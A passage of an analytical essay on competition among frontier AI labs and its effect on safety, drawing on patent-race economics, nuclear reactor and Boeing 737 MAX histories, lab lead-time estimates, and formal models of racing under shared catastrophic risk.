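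Regulators have looked at several of these arrangements. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring a team and licensing its technology can amount to a merger. It cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection anyway, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's cartel office also regarded the deal as a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did so little business there. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid a review.

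The British finding counts against preemption as the motive in that case, since removing a weak competitor protects very little profit. A shortage of people who can build frontier models is a simpler explanation. The licenses in the Inflection and Character.AI deals were also non-exclusive, so the startups could license the same technology to others. A company trying to keep an innovation from its rivals would normally insist on exclusive rights. But the deals resemble the bargain over research teams that Gilbert and Newbery described in 1984, and two leading labs pursued the same small company, Windsurf.

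Purchases meant to stop a product are easier to identify in the drug industry, where databases record the progress of each project. *Killer Acquisitions*, by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021), followed more than 16,000 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. It compared projects whose buyer already had a similar drug, meaning one that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism, with projects whose buyer did not.

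Buyers that already had a similar drug were 23.4% less likely to continue developing the one they acquired than buyers that did not. The drop was greatest when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its own patent, the cases in which a new drug would have replaced the most profit. Deliberate shutdowns would have to make up an estimated 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions in the sample to produce that gap. Purchases of similar drugs also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities, a pattern that poor projects alone would not explain.

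Nobody has made a comparable measurement for AI startups. The share is probably lower there, because little prevents another startup from rebuilding a shelved chatbot, whereas a patent keeps other companies from copying a shelved drug. The most prominent AI deals also led to more development. Suleyman went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models, and Wang took over Meta's attempt to catch up. So far these deals seem to have sped up the buyers' AI development, which weakens the hope that acquiring challengers would give buyers more time to work on safety.

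### The fixed-price reactors

General Electric and Westinghouse were rich companies that spent heavily in the 1960s to win a market for nuclear reactors, a dangerous technology. By then they were the only American makers of turbine-generators, which turn steam into electricity in power stations. They also led in reactors, but utilities had little interest in buying one while coal was cheaper.

Westinghouse sold two large reactors around the end of 1962 with the help of a government subsidy. In 1963, General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, without a subsidy. Such contracts were called "turnkey" because the utility would only have to turn a key to start the plant. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes General Electric's offer as an attempt to outdo Westinghouse. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory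 Commission, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but hoped to stimulate the market. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* adds that manufacturers later acknowledged lowering their prices somewhat for that purpose.

Westinghouse responded with fixed prices of its own. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) lists 13 turnkey plants, seven by General Electric and six by Westinghouse, including the two with subsidies. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14. Utilities reported costs of $1.25 billion for the 13 plants, but building them cost an estimated $2.33 billion. The difference implies losses of about $608 million for General Electric and $471 million for Westinghouse. Montgomery and Quirk call these figures educated guesses, though executives at the two companies also put their combined losses at around $1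 billion.

General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, but the boom in reactor orders had already begun. Utilities ordered 20 reactors that year and 31 the next, mostly at their own financial risk. Many used the turnkey prices as a guide to what a reactor would cost, but the plants they ordered cost two to three times as much.

Manufacturers began selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. The NRC history reports that the government's Atomic Energy Commission issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's opening in 1969. The commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. In 1963 Karl Cohen, General Electric's leading nuclear expert, had advised the company to master each size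 of reactor before moving to the next, but it ignored his advice. Jim Young, who once managed General Electric's nuclear department, said in 1977 that "the whole industry allowed the technology to move too fast", as Wise records.

Size also changed the safety problem. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt even after the reactor has shut down. Engineers trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold the radioactive material in. They were less sure of this for a large one, so the public's safety came to depend on emergency systems that would pump in more water.

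In early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. High steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model may have been a poor guide to a full-sized reactor, but there was no full-sized test for comparison. The dispute that followed was one of several that the NRC describes as often bitter. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings from January 1972 to July 1973 and issued stricter requirements that December. By then 36 reactors were in operation, and Montgomery and Quirk's figures show another 109 in licensing, construction or testing.

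The turnkey contracts were not the only cause of this. Montgomery and Quirk point out that utilities had other reasons to want reactors, including rising coal costs and the wish to depend on more than one fuel. They also find that the turnkey plants' cost problems arose largely after 1966, when construction wages began to rise much faster. So although General Electric chose to take a loss, it probably expected a much smaller one.

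This was preemption only in a loose sense. Both companies paid early to secure a position before the other did, and safety research fell behind because they rushed, as the theory predicts. But neither had a reactor monopoly to defend. Their main competitor was coal, and they cut prices to create demand for a new product. Oyster Creek was therefore closer to a loss leader than to a bid in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. A lab that sells its chatbot below cost to win users is doing something similar.

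The spending also didn't keep others out. A longer NRC history reports that General Electric and Westinghouse had won 77% of reactor orders by 1968. The rest went to two boiler makers, Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. Combustion Engineering sold its first commercial reactor in 1966, during the boom that its larger rivals had paid to start.

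## Close races and secure leads

General Electric and Westinghouse hurried partly because neither was far enough ahead to slow down. Economists model this kind of competition as a race in which firms advance over time and change their effort as the gap between them changes. An auction for a single patent leaves this out, because no firm in it falls behind or catches up. The gap matters for safety because a lab far ahead can spend months on testing without being overtaken.

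### When the follower gives up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny lead can end a race. In their first model, two firms gain experience at the same speed, and experience improves the chance of a discovery. The prize is large enough to pay for one firm's research but not for two. A firm that starts a day early stays a day ahead, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that point and would have to quit, so it does better not to start at all, even though with luck it could have won.

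The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader, which economists call leapfrogging. If research has separate stages, the follower may get lucky and finish one first. It can also catch up in secret, before the leader notices and responds.

The paper's last model shows how effort depends on the gap between the firms. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a firm can rest, take one step for 10 or take two steps for 25, without seeing what its rival is doing. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and if they are tied, they split the prize. The table shows average spending in a period when the leader is one step from the finish.

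| Follower's position | Leader spends | Follower spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| One step behind | 17.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Two steps behind | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When two firms are level, both sprint. A firm one step behind can tie only if it sprints while the leader takes a single step. The leader sprints half the time, just often enough that the follower can expect only to break even by chasing, and the follower gives up 70% of the time. A firm two steps behind can't catch up, so it quits, and the leader finishes at the pace that costs it least.

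A bigger prize makes a small lead less secure. If the prize is 200, for example, a leader one step ahead has to sprint three quarters of the time to discourage the follower.

Frontier AI labs can easily leapfrog one another. They develop models in private, and their rivals often learn how good a model is only when it comes out. New methods can also change which lab leads. A lab that is a few months behind therefore has good reason to keep competing, and the leader should expect it to.

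### Who works hardest

Economists disagree about what the leader does next. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the leader slows down once the follower has quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which progress depends partly on luck. They found that both firms work harder as the gap closes, but the leader always works harder than the follower. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). The leader then tends to pull further away, an outcome that *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a paper on research contests, calls increasing dominance.

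Laboratory experiments support part of this. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired volunteers in a patent race and found that effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, found less support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not bring the race closer to a monopoly. It seems reasonably safe to expect great effort from level rivals, but much less safe to expect a leader to ease off.

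Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, explain why firms that are level with each other try so hard to innovate. As in Arrow's argument, a firm's incentive depends on how much an innovation would add to its present profit. Suppose two level firms earn 30 each when competition is mild and 5 each when it is fierce, while a firm that pulls ahead earns 60 either way. Pulling ahead then adds 30 to a firm's profit under mild competition and 55 under fierce competition. But fierce competition weakens the incentive for a laggard that earns nothing, because drawing level would add only 5 to its profit instead of 30.

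Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents. Innovation rose with competition until roughly the middle of the range, then fell. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close, as the theory predicts. To check that competition was the cause, they used privatizations and other policy changes that had little to do with innovation, and found a curve of the same shape.

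Price cuts may therefore speed up the race between AI labs. If several labs sell similar models and undercut each other, each has more to gain from a model that customers can't get elsewhere. But patents measure innovation, and none of these studies includes a choice about safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

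A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, and its chance of success would then be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would overtake it. A lead of 0.5 or more would let the leader be completely safe.

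More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a race of two. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas when *e* is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
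| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety will win the race or just make its own success more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, even two very capable teams take large risks if they are close together.

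However, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters little. More teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

### How much a small lead decides

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a probability. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

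The effect of knowledge on danger depends on how decisive the race is, which *m* measures. If *m* is 10, a team that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 73% by cutting its safety by 0.1. If *m* is 1, the same cut raises the chance only to 52%, so rivals who know they are close have little reason to accept the added danger, while a team that learns it is far behind may stop competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, which in their main numerical example means an *m* above about 6. They also find that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

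They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race by showing the Americans that they were behind but could catch up. They launched a satellite four months later.

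It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But the lab with the second-best model still has many customers, so a small lead rarely wins the whole market. Telling labs more about each other's progress could therefore raise or lower the risk.

### Being able to afford safety and wanting it

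Together these models predict that a leader with a secure position can be careful without losing the race. Being careful is riskier for near-equals and for laggards with a real chance of catching up, because it could make them lose. A laggard with little chance of catching up may be less of a danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, concludes that a weak laggard won't use a risky technology unless it first draws level.

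The premise that a leader will use its advantage for safety is weak. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader does so because it would lose everything in a disaster and gives up nothing by adding safety once no rival can overtake it. A real lab would bear only part of the damage, and extra safety work can reduce its profits. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and is considering three months of extra tests. The delay would cost the lab $3 billion in profit. The tests would prevent $20 billion of expected damage, but only $1 billion of that would fall on the lab. It would keep its lead if it ran the tests but end up $2 billion worse off, so a lab that cares only about profit would skip them.

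A leader can also use its spare time to get further ahead, as in Harris and Vickers's model, or it can do less. AT&T had about as secure a lead as any company has ever had, and that security allowed it to stop research on magnetic recording. A secure lead removes one obstacle to preventing catastrophes, but the leader still needs a reason to prevent them, which has to come from the law or from the convictions of the people in charge.

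### People and language models in the same game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed 338 participants who played a simple online AI race in pairs. Each participant ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

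The company that had gone further won 100 points, but it could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time in the 60% treatment therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern in that analysis was that participants imitated their rivals. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so.

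The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of a lead disappeared or slightly reversed. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could collect the extra points for Unsafe at no risk. A real AI disaster could also harm the losers of the race.

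Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the seven models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

The models responded to falling behind in different ways. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when in last place. But when the instructions described its company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when in last place (50%).

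These choices may not reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game's rules and on how a round changed the state of play. It was right about the rules 97% of the time but about the state of play only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, which may well do better. Neither experiment is strong evidence about companies, whose managers have more at stake and more time to think. But the human experiment makes it plausible that if one lab rushes, others will too.

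### How long AI leads last

Applying the theory to AI labs requires knowing how far apart they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this in days, using an index of AI capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a public closed model (one whose developer keeps its weights private) had reached the same score.

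On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on this index, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The next-best lab was therefore at most about three months behind Anthropic on the index, and probably less.

The research group Epoch AI, which has its own capability index, finds a slightly longer lag, with open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap isn't clearly shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

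| Who is behind | Lag behind the best closed or US models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

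Leads are longer in hacking, one of the more dangerous skills. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in that field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The lead has also changed quickly. In Epoch AI's record of the best models, OpenAI led at the end of 2024, Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI regained it with o3 on April 16. More recently, Anthropic's models were the first to reach the two levels that Raschka used for comparison, one in June 2026 and the other around the start of September, and Anthropic led again in December.

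No lab has a secure lead in the theory's sense. A secure leader could stop for a thorough safety review and still be ahead afterward, even if a rival had a lucky breakthrough in the meantime. A three-month lead is too short for that. The real lead could be longer than public scores suggest, because labs have private models better than the ones they sell, but rivals can't see that lead any more clearly than outsiders can. The United States as a whole has a longer lead over China, which has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. That gives American labs some room to slow down if they do it together, but a lab acting alone has very little.

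Under this theory, the leading labs are all in a race between near-equals, where effort is greatest and safety suffers most. OpenAI had no secure lead when it shelved a model in September 2026 because of its safety tests, so the strict version of the prediction is already wrong. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits can evidently outweigh a few weeks' delay, though a six-month delay would be a harder test.

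### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing and its European rival Airbus, which make nearly all large passenger jets, are near-equals whose race went badly wrong. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling single-aisle jet with new engines that were expected to burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing's competing jet, the 737, dated from the 1960s, and the company was leaning toward replacing it with an entirely new aircraft.

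American Airlines changed that plan. It had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was close to placing a large order with Airbus, the New York Times reported in 2019. Boeing would have needed about ten years to produce a new aircraft, but only about six to produce a 737 with new engines. In July 2011 American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing jets were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing's board did not approve until the end of August, as the 737 MAX.

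The old 737 design sat close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger new engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep maneuvers this tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far as first planned. The company also persuaded its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

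On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet after takeoff from Jakarta. The jet crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

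After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a final report in September 2020. The report concludes that competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led it to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave the company a strong reason to play down anything new, including MCAS.

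Boeing had evidence of the danger years before the crashes. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The company kept assuming that airline pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 internal survey of employees who checked safety on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

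This fits the prediction about close followers well. Boeing launched its aircraft nine months after Airbus, chose the faster design and treated extra training as a threat to sales. It did so even though the risk was to its own customers' passengers, which gave it a strong commercial reason to be careful. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. If a close race can weaken safety work that a company has a strong commercial reason to do, it is likely to weaken work on preventing catastrophes even more.

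But Airbus was in the same race, and the A320neo had no comparable failure. That plane sat higher off the ground and took the new engines more easily. Boeing and Airbus had also been close rivals for decades while flying became much safer, in part because regulators and airlines demanded it. The House report blames the rivalry, but also the FAA's weak oversight and Boeing's habit of concealing problems. One disaster can't show how much each contributed, and people study this race because it ended in disaster.

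A leader is also more likely to get well ahead of one rival than of five. Suppose each rival independently has a 20% chance of being less than three months behind. A leader with one rival then has an 80% chance of leading by at least three months, but a leader with five has only a 33% chance. When one of two firms gives up, the other can slow down, whereas an AI lab that outlasts one competitor still has several more close behind it. On the other hand, an airline that orders a jet is committed for many years, so Boeing stood to lose American's business for a generation. An AI lab that releases a model two months late can win many of its customers back with the next one, so it has somewhat less reason to panic than Boeing did.

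## Shared catastrophe and the number of firms

A catastrophe at one AI lab could ruin every lab, including the careful ones, whereas Airbus kept selling jets while Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded. Even an accident that killed no one could do this if a government responded by banning frontier training, because the other labs would lose their business too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster also harms every team, but only the winning team's AI can cause one. If any lab can cause a disaster, each additional lab is both another competitor and another possible source of ruin.

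### Two reasons to go too fast

Every lab has a reason to be careful, since a catastrophe could ruin its own business. But two distortions still make each lab move faster than the labs would jointly choose. It ignores the risk that its speed creates for others (the hazard externality), and it counts profit that it merely takes from rivals as a gain (business stealing).

In a hypothetical market of three labs, each worth $500 billion, one lab could release a model a month early. Doing so would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that makes all three labs worthless, an expected loss of $5 billion per lab, or $15 billion in total. The lab would gain $8 billion in profit, $6 billion of it taken from the other two labs. This exceeds its own expected loss of $5 billion, so it releases the model early. An owner of all three labs would wait, because the release would bring in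 only $2 billion of new profit against an expected loss of $15 billion.

Neither distortion alone would keep the lab from waiting. Without business stealing, the lab would gain $2 billion and lose $5 billion. If it had to bear the whole industry's loss, it would gain $8 billion and lose $15 billion. Even the labs' joint interest falls well short of the public's, because the $15 billion excludes losses to everyone who doesn't own a lab.

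### Splitting resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins.

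When more firms share a fixed pool of money, chips and staff, they put more of the pool into speed. For example, a single firm with 1,000 researchers might assign 500 of them to safety. If five firms split the same researchers equally, each might assign only 40 of its 200 to safety. The industry would then have 800 people working on speed instead of 500, and the firm that won the race would have 40 safety researchers instead of 500.

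The model also has a critical number of firms, below which reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, even counting the danger. With more firms than that, the expected value is negative, yet the firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

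Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, more resources make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above it, they make AGI more dangerous, probably because firms race mainly to stop someone else from winning, and richer rivals make that more urgent.

Whether the leading firms' wealth makes AI safer may depend on how many of them there are. Alphabet's $200 billion of capital spending might make AI safer in an industry of two firms and more dangerous in an industry of six. Nobody knows whether the industry is now above or below the critical number of firms, because that number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

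### Gan's racing condition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies both distortions. In the paper's economic model, labs race through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind new AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own AI model and computing power. It uses 5% of that power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its model more capable and serving customers.

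More capability research ends the takeoff period sooner but usually makes it more dangerous, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a faster lab has less of it when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, every lab keeps its ordinary business, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A lab that finishes early is more likely, but not certain, to win the prize.

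Gan measures danger as hazard added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of a catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces this total. In Gan's main scenario V rises as labs speed up, so labs add research until V reaches a level at which speeding up further no longer pays. When labs race, that level is

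V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where

- N is the number of labs;
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less money is worth if it comes a month later;
- κ (kappa) is the strength of the contest, or how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize;
- π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of the period (not the number 3.14).

The racing condition comes from comparing what a lab loses and gains by finishing a month earlier. Each of N equal labs accounts for 1/N of the hazard, so one lab's haste adds V/N to the total. This lowers every lab's expected value by a fraction V/N, but the hurrying lab considers only its own loss. It gains r by getting its money sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N through better odds of winning the prize. The lab stops speeding up when V/N equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

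A rule that sets the same research share for every lab changes both sides of this comparison. The damage to all the labs now counts, and their odds of winning the prize stay the same because they all finish together. Under the best such rule for the industry, the labs stop at V = r. A lab with no rivals would also stop there, since the rest of the formula disappears when N is 1.

Gan's main scenario has three labs, with r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. At that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under the racing condition, labs reject a month's delay unless it cuts the hazard by at least 0.75 plus 7.5 percentage points, or about 8.3. Under a common rule, they would accept a month's delay that cut it by 0.25 points. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 points of the difference and business stealing for 7.5.

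### What the model gives for two, three and four labs

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, no business stealing | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
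| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Four labs already race as fast as they can, leaving 5% of their computing power for safety research. The common rule comes close to halting them. They still make progress under it because their computing power doubles every six months, but they take almost six years to reach the end of the takeoff period. Few governments or investors would accept that. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

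The share of the danger due to each distortion depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing business stealing first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the chance under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it only to 33%, and removing business stealing then closes the last 39% of the gap. Business stealing's share averages 65% over the two orders. The order matters because the distortions multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large.

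One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Gan's model, rivals don't always slow down, because their response to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down if a firm credibly commits to slowing down itself.

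By the same reasoning, Gan expects little from the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, and more from a world where labs publish every finding immediately.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that labs may not slow down as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because a lab suffers the catastrophe whether it or a rival deploys the dangerous system.

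Two players in Tan's model race to deploy AGI worth W. The first to deploy it, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. Otherwise each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)pW − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpW − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player would rather lead whenever (1 − 2S)pW exceeds I, however large D is.

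For example, suppose the AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gains nothing from it. If a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200. If it costs 10,000, they expect −1,930 and −2,000. Leading is better by 70 either way, so both players rush to deploy something they expect to harm them. With the smaller catastrophe, this happens for any AGI worth between 12.5 and 262.5. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

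Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player in the first case believes a rival's AGI would have only a 70% chance of being safe, it expects −300 from following, so leading is better by 170 instead of 70. This extra motive does grow with the size of the catastrophe. A lab that worries about extinction and distrusts its competitors could therefore be among the fastest.

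Tan's result depends heavily on what the rival does if a player waits. In the comparison above, the rival deploys immediately, and just as dangerously. If the rival would also wait, both would get 0, which is better than the leader's −130, so neither would want to deploy. Tan reports that a 2025 model from RAND, a policy research institute, has a stable outcome in which both sides hold back, provided the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

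Tan replies that the players in RAND's model decide before the race begins, whereas real ones are already racing and expect their rivals to continue. This may be too pessimistic, because Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that even firms in the middle of a race will eventually stop if each can see immediately when the other stops.

Tan adds that the loss would still cancel out with more than two players. If so, reducing six labs to two would leave this motive as strong as before.

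### Whether fewer firms would be safer

Dziuda states the simplest conclusion from these models: "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". The argument that regulators should therefore welcome mergers between AI labs relies on several premises, some much weaker than others.

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the three labs all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets κ at the value that would make them do so. The calibration therefore can't be evidence that labs devote this much computing power to capability research.

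The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Business stealing then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the hazard externality matters more. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed behavior. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though their questions weren't specifically about a fast takeoff.

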